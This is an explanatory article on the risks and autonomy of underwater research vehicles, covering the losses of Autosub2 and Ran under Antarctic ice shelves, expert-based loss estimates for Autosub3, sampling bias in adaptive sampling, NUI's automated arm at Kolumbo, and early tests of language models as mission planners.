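Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a ship can't steer a submerged vehicle by radio. The vehicle can't use positioning satellites either, because their signals fade out within centimetres of the surface. Sound travels much further in water, but only at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes ten seconds to travel 15 kilometres. Most acoustic modems work over just a few kilometres and carry data far more slowly than radio. Steve McPhail, who led the team operating a later vehicle, Autosub3, said in The Engineer's *Robo-sub surveys glacier* that it had "no connecting wires with the ship and no pilot".

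An AUV in trouble in open water can float to the surface and radio its position to the ship, but under an ice shelf it would float up against the ice. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, put the chance of recovering a stranded vehicle at almost zero. A robot on a cable might reach a vehicle within a few hundred metres of the shelf's edge. Further in, people could try drilling through the ice with hot water, but this would be very expensive and they would need to know the vehicle's position accurately.

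The vehicle therefore has to find its own way out by dead reckoning, working out its position from its speed, its heading and the time since its last known position. Autosub3 sent sound pulses to the seabed and used the change in pitch of the echoes to measure its speed over the ground. A gyrocompass gave its heading. No outside signal corrects the calculated position, so errors build up. If the compass is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the vehicle will be nearly 90 metres off course after 50 kilometres.

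People choose the route and the meeting point in advance, but they can leave some decisions to the vehicle. On one mission, the operators programmed Autosub3 to stay 100 metres above the seabed and turn back when the gap between seabed and ice became too small. It also had software to avoid collisions.

Surfacing is the usual emergency response to a fault, but under ice it can lead to the loss of the vehicle. During one open-water trial, Autosub3 aborted its mission and surfaced after its internal network failed. That is sensible in open water, but under an ice shelf it is better to head for the meeting point, which requires working propulsion, navigation and power. If the power fails, a buoyant vehicle drifts up to the ice and stays there.

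### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

Autosub2, an underwater vehicle built and operated by the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, England, disappeared on 16 February 2005 during its second mission under an ice shelf. It was beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the seaward edge of Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf. According to *Measurements beneath an Antarctic ice shelf* (2006), a mission under the same shelf had found that the roughness of the ice base varied widely and that water well above the surface freezing point periodically entered the cavity beneath the shelf.

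The official inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 concluded that a technical failure on the vehicle was the cause, but could not identify the failure without examining the wreck. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged two explanations equally likely: the vehicle lost power, or an abort command ended its mission. Either could have left it resting against the underside of the ice.

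The inquiry also estimated where the fault had originated, giving a 52% chance to manufacturing or assembly, 25% to maintenance, 14% to design, 7% to operations and 1% to external factors. These percentages are the opinions of a group of experts. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, explain that the experts met and had to agree on a single answer to each question, which can lead people to follow the group instead of their own judgment.

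Strutt recommended paying particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring, because Autosub2 had so many connections and places where water could leak in. This was reasonable, given what happened to its replacement, Autosub3. After the network failure in July 2005 made Autosub3 surface, tests found badly crimped joints in its wiring. This shows how an assembly mistake can trigger an abort, though not that Autosub2 had the same fault.

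The inquiry judged the team's engineering practices sound but considered the lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability and technical risk a major management weakness. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, its two key recommendations were to develop a risk management strategy suited to AUVs and to analyse the vehicle's reliability before future campaigns.

### Ran under the Dotson ice shelf

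Ran was a seven-metre AUV that the University of Gothenburg bought with a grant of 38 million Swedish kronor. In 2022, it spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica. It travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, went up to 17 kilometres into the cavity, and mapped the ice with sonar from about 50 metres below. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that the western part of the shelf melts so fast because strong currents erode its base. The survey also revealed plateaus and dune-like shapes that existing models cannot explain.

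Some of these missions lasted more than 24 hours without communication. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the US and British project that Ran's team worked with, the team built up to them in stages. Ran first surveyed near the seabed and outside the ice, and the team used what it learned to plan missions closer to the underside of the shelf. Working in stages reduces the risk of running into something unexpected, but it does less to prevent random breakdowns, which could happen on any of the extra missions.

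The team returned in January 2024 on the South Korean icebreaker Araon, hoping to measure what had changed. Ran completed several dives under the nearby Thwaites Glacier and one repeat dive under Dotson. On the expedition's last planned mission, Ran did not appear at the meeting point. The Araon broke off its journey home, and the team searched with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones but found nothing.

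In the project's own statement, the expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, says that Ran is "very likely still deep under Dotson Ice Shelf", the target of its last mission. Press reports often gave the impression that Ran had disappeared under Thwaites. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024), for example, mentions the dives under Thwaites and then the loss, without naming Dotson.

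It is still unknown why Ran did not reach the meeting point. A collision, a navigation error, a power failure or a narrow passage could each explain it, and the search found nothing to distinguish between them. Any measurements stored on board during the final mission were lost with the vehicle.

Ran had previously completed more than 40 missions under ice, which Wåhlin said had given the team confidence. That was too few missions to show that the risk of loss was very low. A vehicle with a 2% chance of loss per mission would survive 40 missions about 45% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would survive them about 13% of the time.

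The university wanted to replace Ran, but insurance would cover only its residual value, so the team had to look for money to cover the rest of the price of a new vehicle. Wåhlin told The Maritime Executive that the research had been important enough to justify the risk to the equipment.

### How an owner can accept a risk in advance

In the National Oceanography Centre's method, the vehicle's owner first states what chance of loss is acceptable. For Autosub3, the owner was the centre's director. Griffiths and Trembanis say the calculation was purely financial, covering the vehicle's cost, its running costs, how much use the owner had already got from it and the owner's appetite for risk.

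The lead scientist lists the missions, including how far the vehicle would travel in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Engineers then estimate the chance of losing the vehicle. If it exceeds the owner's limit, they have to reduce the risk or drop some missions. This makes a person responsible for the decision before the launch, while it is still possible to stop.

By 2008, only two autonomous underwater vehicles had attempted missions under ice shelves, and both were lost. There were too few missions to calculate a useful loss rate, but there were plenty of smaller faults to study. Autosub3 had 67 faults in about 2,180 kilometres of travel, or one every 33 kilometres. Mechanical problems accounted for about 30% of them and human error for 10%.

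Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, used 63 of these faults to estimate the risk of losing the vehicle. They asked eight outside experts how likely each fault would be to cause its loss in different environments. Griffiths had previously made these judgments alone, which critics considered too insular.

The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The team used these ratings as weights when averaging the answers:

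combined probability = Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here pᵢ is one expert's estimate of the chance of loss and wᵢ is that expert's confidence. If one expert says 20% with a confidence of 4 and another says 80% with a confidence of 1, the combined estimate is (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 5, or 32%.

The risk of losing a vehicle depended heavily on the environment. In one incident, Autosub3 failed to home in on a signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction. The combined chance that this would lead to loss was 2% in open water but 48% under an ice shelf.

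The next step converts these estimates into a survival curve, which gives the chance that the vehicle will still be safe after travelling a certain distance. The team adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive:

S(r) = Π(1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ)

S(r) is the probability that the vehicle survives to distance r. Pᵢ is the chance that fault i would cause the vehicle to be lost, and nᵢ is the number of records that reach at least the distance at which fault i occurred. The product includes every fault up to distance r.

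Suppose the record contains 20 missions. On one of them, a fault with a 50% chance of causing loss appeared at 10 kilometres, a distance that all 20 had reached. This lowers the survival probability to 1 − 0.5/20 = 97.5%. Another fault, with a 40% chance of causing loss, appeared at 40 kilometres, which only eight missions had reached. This multiplies the survival probability by 1 − 0.4/8 = 95%, so the chance of surviving beyond 40 kilometres is 0.975 × 0.95, or about 93%. Because fewer missions went that far, the second fault lowers the curve more, even though the experts considered it less dangerous.

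### How early faults could make later missions safer

The survival curve for Autosub3 fell steeply at first and then flattened. In the more optimistic version, the probability of survival fell by 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and by only two more over the next 70.

Based on this pattern, Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, proposed reducing the risk by having the vehicle first travel a set distance in water where the ship could recover it. The crew would send it under the ice only if it had no serious problem. If the chance of surviving 30 kilometres is 90% and the chance of surviving 100 kilometres is 88%, a vehicle that has survived the first 30 has a 0.88 / 0.90, or about 98%, chance of completing the remaining 70.

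This works only if serious faults tend to appear early. It is reasonable to expect that of loose connections and assembly mistakes, but a run in open water can't test whether the vehicle will get stuck in a narrow passage under the ice.

The team used the method to plan Autosub3's campaign beneath Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica in January 2009. The smaller of two plans included three 60-kilometre missions under the outer part of the ice shelf. The larger one added three 120-kilometre missions. Sea ice in front of the glacier would make either plan longer and riskier.

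| Plan | Loss probability the director accepted | First estimate | Distance to travel in recoverable water first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Smaller, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Larger, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Larger, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Each range runs from the optimistic experts' estimate to the pessimistic experts'. All the estimates were well above the director's limits. The engineers then redesigned a faulty actuator, excluded that mission's faults from the calculation and added the preliminary distance in water from which the vehicle could be recovered. They also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten short missions without a fault. Brito and colleagues report revised estimates of 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, exactly the limits the director had accepted.

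This showed clearly what the team would have to do to meet a limit. But it left no margin for error, even though the first estimates had differed by up to a factor of two depending on which experts the team used.

### A collision under Pine Island Glacier

The sea was unexpectedly free of ice when the ship arrived, so the team followed the larger plan. After a test in open water, Autosub3 completed three missions under the ice, each time going about 30 kilometres in.

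The fourth mission was supposed to go 60 kilometres under the ice. After 55 kilometres, Autosub3's collision avoidance failed, and at some point the vehicle hit the ice. The impact damaged its nose, some of the plumbing for its water sensors and a connector for acoustic communication. The emergency program ended the survey, and the vehicle still navigated back to the meeting point. The mission also revealed a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, which the scientists wanted to study further.

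The team now had to decide whether to risk two more missions. The engineers could repair the damage, but they needed a new estimate of the risk. Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like this would lead to the loss of the vehicle 58% of the time. Brito and Griffiths added this to the record and fitted a smooth curve:

S(r) = exp[−(r / 3055)^0.5716]

The distance r is in kilometres. The exponent is less than one, so the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further. From this curve, they estimated a 5% chance of losing the vehicle on each of the two remaining missions, and a 9% chance over both. The director approved both missions.

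The 5% figure assumes that the 48 kilometres of monitored travel Brito and Griffiths describe are the first part of the 100 kilometres under the ice. If the vehicle instead travels 48 kilometres in water where it can be recovered and then another 100 under the ice, their curve gives about 8% per mission, or 15% for both missions. The second calculation seems closer to what happened, since Autosub3 travelled about 110 kilometres under the ice on its next survey. The director had accepted 20% for the original campaign, so the higher estimate might not have changed the decision.

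At the scientists' request, the team also changed Autosub3's routes to follow the seabed in both directions, rather than the ice above. After a successful test in open water, the vehicle completed both missions and explored more of the ridge. In total, it travelled 510 kilometres under the ice. Marine Technology News reports that its data helped scientists identify a probable cause of the glacier's thinning, and that the vehicle is now out of service.

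The campaign succeeded, but its success is weak evidence that the risk estimate was accurate. If the chance of losing the vehicle were 5% per mission, all six missions under the ice would succeed 74% of the time, and if it were 20%, they would still all succeed 26% of the time.

Small risks add up over a vehicle's life. At a 5% chance of loss per mission, the pⁿ formula gives a 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% chance of surviving 14 missions. A vehicle that survives all 14 still has a 5% chance of loss on the next one, unless its condition or the mission has changed. To keep the total risk for six equally dangerous missions below 10%, an owner would need a risk of no more than about 1.7% on each.

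### Why the experts disagreed

The eight experts disagreed widely about how dangerous the faults would be under ice shelves. Across all the faults, the most optimistic expert's estimates averaged a 7% chance that a fault would cause the loss of the vehicle, while the most pessimistic expert's averaged 39%. For the incident in which Autosub3 headed in an uncontrolled direction, estimates ranged from 1% to 90%.

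Some experts disagreed because they read the question differently. Before one launch, engineers found and fixed a loose rudder and a loose stern plane. Six experts considered the risk negligible because the fault had been fixed. The other two gave much higher estimates because they imagined the fault going unnoticed or appearing during a mission. Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations that experts reconsider or complete their answers, and attributed 15 of them to misunderstandings about the assumptions.

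Clearer questions could resolve these cases, but some disagreement would remain, because experts can reasonably differ about whether a damaged vehicle would find its way out of an unmapped cavity. An average of 50% could mean that every expert thinks survival and loss are equally likely, or that half expect the vehicle to survive and half expect it to be lost. The range of answers is therefore useful to an owner.

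Averaging can also give one expert a lot of influence, because an extreme estimate can dominate an average of small probabilities even when a low confidence rating reduces its weight. When Autosub3 headed off course on another mission, one expert gave an 80% chance of loss in open water but rated their confidence at only 2. A second gave 30% with a confidence of 5. The other six gave very low estimates, so these two together contributed about 14 times as much to the weighted total as the rest, and the combined estimate was 11%.

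The team tried to preserve the disagreement by making separate optimistic and pessimistic curves, but it changed how it grouped the experts. In the 2008 report, it classed the two experts with the lowest average estimates for ice shelves, both around 7%, as optimists. In the 2009 paper, it moved one of them to the pessimistic group and replaced her in the optimistic group with an expert whose average was 20%. The gap between the two curves therefore depends partly on how the team divided the experts.

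### Too few missions and uncertain repairs

All the missions in Autosub3's original fault record took place in open water, so the experts had to imagine what each fault would have done under an ice shelf. They also considered faults one at a time, although two minor faults can be dangerous together. For example, a navigation error might be harmless unless the collision avoidance also fails.

A fault record from open water can't include a collision with an ice shelf, so the team could add that risk only after Autosub3 hit the ice on its fourth mission under Pine Island Glacier. The vehicle's record may also overstate some risks, because most of its campaigns were meant to improve its reliability and included severe tests.

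It is also uncertain whether a repair will work. Before the Pine Island campaign, the team left the faults from mission 402 out of the risk calculation because the engineers understood the actuator problem and had redesigned the part. The optimistic experts had given one of those faults, a flooded actuator, an 89% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. Leaving it out assumes that the repair is certain to work. If the repair has a 90% chance of working, the fault should stay in the calculation, and its probability of causing a loss should be 0.1 × 0.89, or about 9%.

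A replacement part can bring new problems, as happened with Autosub3 during trials in Norway in 2007. The crew fitted a newly designed rudder actuator before a dive, but it overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. An incorrect current limit may have contributed to the damage, and so may wiring that the crew had tied too tightly and covered with insulating tape. The team's later estimates included a serious new fault from these trials.

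Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that risk estimates for autonomous vehicles depend heavily on experts' opinions about whether a repair will work, and that earlier research had not examined how reliable those opinions are. Operators could start to measure their reliability by recording the probability experts give that each repair will work and later checking whether the fault came back.

Researchers later developed models to make better use of limited information. *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss During their Missions* describes a network of linked probabilities that can update the chance of loss as new information arrives and revise the survival curve. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* (2019) combines imprecise expert judgments with a simulation of how influences on risk affect one another over time. Chen (2023)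 reviews earlier methods and proposes new ones to support safety decisions in harsh environments.

These methods can make the assumptions clearer and the calculations quicker to update, but they still need evidence from real missions. Autosub3 completed six missions in the 2009 campaign, but by the 3/n rule it would take 60 missions without a loss, under comparable conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the risk of loss is below 5% per mission.

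## Underwater vehicles that choose where to take samples

Autosub3 and Ran followed routes that people had mostly planned in advance. Other underwater vehicles use adaptive sampling, which means they use their latest measurements to choose where or what to measure next. This suits the ocean, where a patch of algae can move before a ship gets back to it. But if a robot spends most of its time in unusual water, the average of its readings can be wrong even when each reading is accurate.

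### Following a layer of algae near Hawaii

In much of the open ocean, microscopic algae form a layer about 100 metres down, where they get some light from above and nutrients from below. Satellites can't detect this layer, which drifts with the current and can rise or fall by 36 metres in four hours. *A system of coordinated autonomous robots for Lagrangian studies of microbes* (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) describes how three robots stayed with one patch of the layer in March and April 2018. People chose the starting point, near the centre of an eddy north of the Hawaiian Islands, using satellite maps of sea level and measurements from a ship.

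An AUV called Aku followed the layer and collected the samples. A second AUV, Opah, tracked Aku by sound and spiralled up and down nearby, measuring the water above and below it. A surface vehicle called Mola also tracked Aku and relayed its position and status by satellite to the scientists on the ship.

Aku found the layer by diving from the surface to 260 metres while measuring chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and recording the water temperature where chlorophyll peaked. On the way back up it stopped at that temperature. It then steered by temperature alone, rising when the water was too cold and sinking when it was too warm. This works because the algae tend to stay in water of the same density, which in this part of the ocean depends mainly on temperature. Meanwhile Aku circled within a radius of about 10 metres so that it drifted with the water.

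A timer triggered most of the sampling, usually every three hours, because the biologists wanted to compare different times of day. The robot therefore chose its depth but not when to sample. Aku took about an hour to collect each sample, pumping roughly 1.6 litres of seawater through filters and preserving what they caught.

Over two deployments, each with several days underwater without surfacing, Aku collected 64 samples from the layer. It stayed within 0.15 °C of its target temperature 98.4% of the time.

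### How the team checked that Aku was in the right place

Aku steered by temperature, so the temperature figure shows that its depth control worked but can't show that the algae were still at that temperature. Opah's chlorophyll readings were a better check on the algae.

Opah's data were less useful for the first day and a half, when it couldn't track Aku steadily and the two vehicles drifted apart. Late on 18 March, the data seemed to show Aku leaving the layer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the vehicles and point out that Aku was still at its target temperature. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence that Aku stayed in the layer is weaker for that period. Later in the first deployment and throughout the second, Opah stayed close, and its profiles showed Aku in the layer.

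Currents measured from the ship, within 5 kilometres of Aku, matched the vehicle's drift in speed and direction. As another check, the crew released a conventional drifter, a surface float attached to an underwater sail at 120 metres. The drifter travelled further than Aku, probably because faster currents near the surface pulled on the float and its line.

Laboratory staff then compared Aku's samples with water that the ship had collected in bottles. They measured RNA, which breaks down easily. Aku's samples had stayed at sea temperature for up to six days, but their RNA was about as well preserved as RNA in samples frozen on the ship. Both sets contained more RNA at the depth of the algae layer than at 50 or 250 metres.

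The main biological finding was a fall in total RNA in the layer between the two deployments. Median pigment concentration fell by 43% and the number of very small algae by 45%. The eddy had weakened in the meantime, so less nutrient-rich water was probably reaching the algae. Zhang and colleagues checked that sunlight had been similar and that Aku had not sampled a different part of the eddy. But they followed only one eddy, and other changes over those two weeks could have contributed.

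### A planner and a robot arm at the Kolumbo volcano

In November 2019, a team led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) took the vehicle Nereid Under Ice (NUI) to Kolumbo, an active underwater volcano near the Greek island of Santorini. NUI can work as an AUV, but here an optical fibre about as thin as a human hair connected it to the ship. NASA helped fund the work as practice for exploring oceans on the moons of Jupiter and Saturn.

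To narrow the search, a ship mapped the seabed with sonar and robotic underwater gliders looked for signs of vents. A planning program called Spock then chose where to explore. Its developer, Ben Ayton, explains in WHOI's *Spock versus the volcano* that it uses logic to select places likely to be scientifically valuable or unusual.

*Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (Billings, Pizarro and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that controlled NUI's arm. Software uses images from cameras on the vehicle and the arm's wrist to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, then plans a path around obstacles to the target. At Kolumbo, the arm carried a suction hose to a mat of microbes, collected a sample and returned to its resting position.

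WHOI (2020) called this the first known automated sample taken by a robotic arm in the ocean. The claim applies only to robotic arms, since Billings and colleagues cite a Japanese AUV that had already collected shells from the seabed with an extendable suction device.

People still did a good deal of the work.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing sites to explore | Spock, for most of the five dives |
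| Steering NUI to a site | A human pilot, on at least one of Spock's choices |
| Picking the patch of microbes | A biologist watching the video |
| Marking the target and approving each movement | An operator on the ship |
| Planning and making the arm's movements | Software |

According to WHOI, Spock's choices caused some tension because several scientists preferred sites they already knew. The expedition's leader, Rich Camilli, overruled them and said afterwards that every site Spock picked had been scientifically relevant. One contained small vents that a geologist on the team had not seen on earlier visits. This is encouraging, but Camilli was judging his own project. The team also did not send NUI to a matching set of sites chosen by people, and almost any unexplored part of an active volcano might have produced something new.

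The arm also failed at one task, picking up a tool and putting it somewhere else, because its shoulder joint stopped about 8° from where the software had sent it. With the arm fully extended to 1.3 metres, that error moves the gripper by about 18 centimetres. Another arm of the same model had completed the task in the laboratory, where the largest joint error was about 1.5°. Tests on one arm therefore did not establish how another of the same model would behave at sea.

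Conditions at Kolumbo were difficult for the cameras too. Fine sediment and featureless mats covered the seabed, and particles in the water scattered the light. The software could reconstruct the edges of the vehicle but very little of the seabed.

### What operators could see and stop

At Kolumbo, the control software ran on a computer on the ship. It displayed each planned movement of the arm and carried it out only after the operator confirmed it. The operator could also stop the arm immediately. This close supervision was possible because the fibre carried live video. NUI was sitting on the seabed during these movements, so pausing was usually safe.

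The scientists near Hawaii had much less information. They could use Mola to follow Aku's position and status and to intervene if something went wrong, and Opah surfaced every few hours to send temperature, salinity and chlorophyll readings. But they had no live view of the sampler, so they would have learned of a spoiled sample only after recovering Aku.

A vehicle could send less data and still let people approve its plans. Billings and colleagues estimate that one video feed for steering an arm by hand takes 100 kilobytes to 3 megabytes a second, while occasional images and a description of the scene would take 3 to 30 kilobytes a second. The lower rate might fit a satellite link from a ship to shore, but most acoustic modems are too slow even for that. A free-swimming AUV with an arm would therefore have to make some movements without approval or wait a long time for each approval.

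### Why a robot that seeks out algae overestimates them

Suppose 90% of the water in a region holds 1 unit of chlorophyll and the other 10% holds 5 units. The true average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

A robot programmed to look for algae might spend half its time in the rich patch. Its average reading is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0

This is more than twice the true value, even with a perfect sensor. Like any systematic error, it does not shrink with more readings.

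In *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling*, the statisticians Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010) define preferential sampling as sampling in which the choice of locations depends statistically on the quantity being measured. They tested its effect on kriging, a standard method for estimating the value at an unvisited place from measurements around it. They simulated maps with an average value of 4 and took 100 measurements from each. In the preferential version, a location one unit above average was about seven times as likely to be sampled as an average one.

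| How they chose the 100 locations | Average error in the estimate | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 0 | about 0.4 |
| In clusters unrelated to the values | about 0 | about 0.8 |
| More often where values were high | about +1.0 | about 1.5 |

The second row separates imprecision from bias. Bunching measurements makes an estimate less precise, but biases it only if the bunches are in unusually high or low places.

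The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. Diggle and colleagues also studied two surveys of lead in moss in Galicia, northern Spain. The 1997 survey concentrated on areas where people expected lead levels to change sharply over short distances, and found an average of 4.72 micrograms per gram. A survey on a regular grid in 2000 found 2.15. Although the 1997 average was higher, that survey's samples were concentrated in the north, where readings were lower than in the south. Allowing for this raised the statisticians' estimate for the most polluted location in 1997 from about 6.0 to 7.7. This result depends on assuming that average pollution could have changed between the surveys, and the statisticians needed the regular grid to estimate the effect reliably.

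### Correcting the average

If the robot's operators know how likely each place was to be sampled, they can correct the average by giving less weight to places the robot favoured. The usual method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of places the robot could have sampled, yᵢ is the reading at place i, and πᵢ is the probability that the robot would sample place i.

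Suppose the region has 1,000 equal cells, 100 rich and 900 poor, and the robot samples 50 cells of each kind at random. A rich cell had a 50 in 100 chance of selection, so each rich reading counts as 5 / 0.5 = 10. A poor cell had a 50 in 900 chance, so each poor reading counts as 1 × 18 = 18. The corrected average is

(50 × 10 + 50 × 18) / 1,000 = 1.4

which is the right answer. The correction has a cost, because the 50 poor readings now have to represent 900 cells. If all readings are equally noisy, these 100 are only as informative about the average as 61 spread in proportion to area. Oversampling the rich patch can still be efficient if its readings vary much more. In this example, an even split would be ideal if the rich readings varied nine times as much as the poor ones.

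Shaddick and Zidek (2012), in *Unbiasing estimates from preferentially sampled spatial data*, explain that reweighting requires each site's probability of selection to be above zero and either known or possible to estimate. They applied it to data from British monitors of black smoke, a form of air pollution. The network shrank from nearly 2,000 sites in 1965 to about 200 by the end of the century. Officials tended to close the cleaner sites, so averages from the remaining monitors increasingly overstated pollution. Reweighting generally lowered the annual averages.

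Underwater robots can fail to meet these conditions in several ways. If the robot never enters the poor water, weighting cannot make up for the missing samples. The operators may also misjudge the size of the rich patch. If they think it covers 20% of the region when it covers 10%, the corrected average comes out as 1.8. And if the patch grows or drifts during the survey, probabilities calculated at the start will be wrong by the end.

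While following the algae, Aku had almost no chance of sampling water at other temperatures. Its 64 samples from the layer therefore can't give an average for the whole water column under any weighting. Zhang and colleagues didn't need that average because they were studying the layer itself, and Opah's profiles covered the rest of the column. The danger is that someone may later take Aku's readings from a database without knowing how the vehicle chose its depth.

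There is another solution when a robot bases each choice only on data that it has recorded. *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) gives the argument for a survey in two stages. Let X₀ and Y₀ be the first locations and readings, and X₁ and Y₁ the later ones. For any possible map of the chlorophyll, the probability of getting these data is

P(X₀) × P(Y₀ | X₀, map) × P(X₁ | X₀, Y₀) × P(Y₁ | X₁, map)

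The third term describes how the robot chose its later locations. It doesn't depend on the map, because the robot used only its earlier readings to choose. It therefore multiplies the probability of every possible map by the same number and doesn't affect which fits best, so an analyst can fit a map to all the data without modelling the robot's choices. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (2015) extends the argument to any number of stages.

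Even with this argument, the simple average of 3.0 is still wrong. The argument requires a reasonable statistical model of how chlorophyll varies between readings, and the analyst has to keep the early readings that guided the robot. It fails if someone redirects the vehicle because of something the data don't include. At Kolumbo, for example, the biologist picked a patch of microbes by eye, so anyone using that sample to estimate how common the microbes were would need to know why she chose it and what she passed over.

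A robot can make later analysis much easier by spending part of each mission on a random or evenly spaced survey. If 20 of its 100 readings come from such a survey, those 20 give an unbiased average on their own, and the robot can still use the other 80 to follow the algae. The software should also log every option it considered and the probability of choosing each. Neither step corrects errors in the sensor itself, such as the salinity drift on the Argo floats.

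### Language models as mission planners

Spock and Aku's control software are each designed for a narrow task. Several groups are now testing whether general-purpose language models can plan marine missions from written instructions, though most of the groups have little evidence from the sea so far.

In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model*, Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2025) used models such as GPT-4 to turn instructions into plans for a surface vessel, and revised the plans using feedback from the vessel's controllers. Their results come from simulation, and operating a surface vessel is easier than operating an autonomous underwater vehicle because a surface vessel can use radio and satellite positioning.

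*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) reports a simulated test in which three models, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, judged whether an underwater vehicle had the equipment for a mission. One version of the vehicle lacked the arm it needed to test anodes, the pieces of metal that protect underwater structures from corrosion. Each model could still judge the mission fully possible in at least one configuration. The researchers ran each setup five times, which is too few to estimate a success rate. A conventional program could prevent this mistake by comparing the equipment a mission needs with a list of what is on board.

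A language model may choose a sensible action but run the thrusters for the wrong length of time, so the vehicle drifts into an obstacle. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) use a language model to choose the action and a second neural network, trained to predict how the vehicle moves, to set its duration. They report 96% accuracy in identifying navigable water from satellite images, charts and forecasts, but this figure measures mapping for a surface vehicle, not the share of missions an underwater vehicle completed.

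The Kolumbo team tried controlling NUI's arm with typed or spoken commands such as "go to the sample location". Billings and colleagues report that this worked in several tests, but they call it a proof of concept and give no success rate. The software was much more limited than a current language model. It matched each command to a fixed list of tools and steps, so a misunderstood phrase could only select the wrong item from that list. A newer model could keep this useful safety feature by choosing from the same kind of list.

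In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) argue that language models should not control underwater vehicles at present. They work at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, and in their experience much of the effort in sea trials goes into working out what has gone wrong. An instrument may restart, the acoustic link may weaken and the vehicle may briefly lose its speed measurement, none of which is serious alone. They think a language model could put these events in order and suggest likely causes, while conventional software keeps control of the vehicle. Their view is based on experience, and they report no trial results.

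Their division of labour seems right for now. They also suggest running a language model on the vehicle to pick the most useful information to send over a slow link, but a model that picks badly could leave out the fault that operators most need to know about. Battery level, position and alarms should therefore go out on a fixed schedule that the model can't change.

### Limits on the vehicle and responsibility for it

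A planner that chooses its own sites needs operating limits that it can't change. The hardware sets some of these limits. NUI can dive to 2,000 metres, travel up to 20 kilometres from its ship while attached to the fibre, and run for six to eight hours on its battery. A plan also needs spare time, because stirred-up mud can leave the cameras useless until the water clears. Aku's operators set a maximum depth of 260 metres for the first search, and its sampler could hold at most 60 cartridges.

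Risk is harder to limit because it depends on the site. Ayton, Williams and Camilli, in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, describe a planner whose limit on the chance of failure rises with the expected scientific reward. Operators might accept a 1% chance of a collision for a routine site, for example, and 5% for an exceptional one. Scientists already reason this way, but here the software estimates the reward as well as the risk. If it overestimates the reward at a site, the risk limit there will also be too high. A fixed maximum, like the one Autosub3's owner set before each campaign, would limit the effect of that error.

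Protected areas need a firm boundary, with a margin for drift in an autonomous underwater vehicle's calculated position. If the vehicle could be 90 metres from its calculated position, the boundary in its software should be at least 90 metres outside a protected reef. Permission to enter an area may not include permission to remove anything from it, so the planner needs separate rules for travelling, touching the seabed and taking samples.

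Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states have the right to regulate research in their waters, and they give permission to people and institutions. Billings and colleagues thank the Greek foreign ministry for permitting the Kolumbo expedition, and Costa Rica's environment ministry and conservation agency for permitting an earlier one. It is less settled whether a small uncrewed vehicle counts as a vessel under the rules for avoiding collisions.

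Spock could not take responsibility for a damaged vent or a lost vehicle. Camilli decided that the team would follow its choices, a pilot steered, and an operator approved the arm's movements, so a person was responsible for each decision. Assigning this responsibility becomes harder as crews shrink. Zhang and colleagues expect their robots eventually to travel to a site and work there while people supervise from shore. Before such a mission, the owner should name the person who can stop it, state how long the vehicle may continue after losing contact, and arrange for someone to recover it.

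## Spacecraft and Mars rovers that plan and observe on their own

The scientists near Hawaii could intervene through a relay vehicle if their sampling robot got into trouble. Spacecraft operators have to wait much longer even to learn that something is wrong. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs the agency's Mars rovers, and its *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the average distance to Mars as about 225 million kilometres. A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel that far, so a reply reaches a rover at least 25 minutes after it sends a message.

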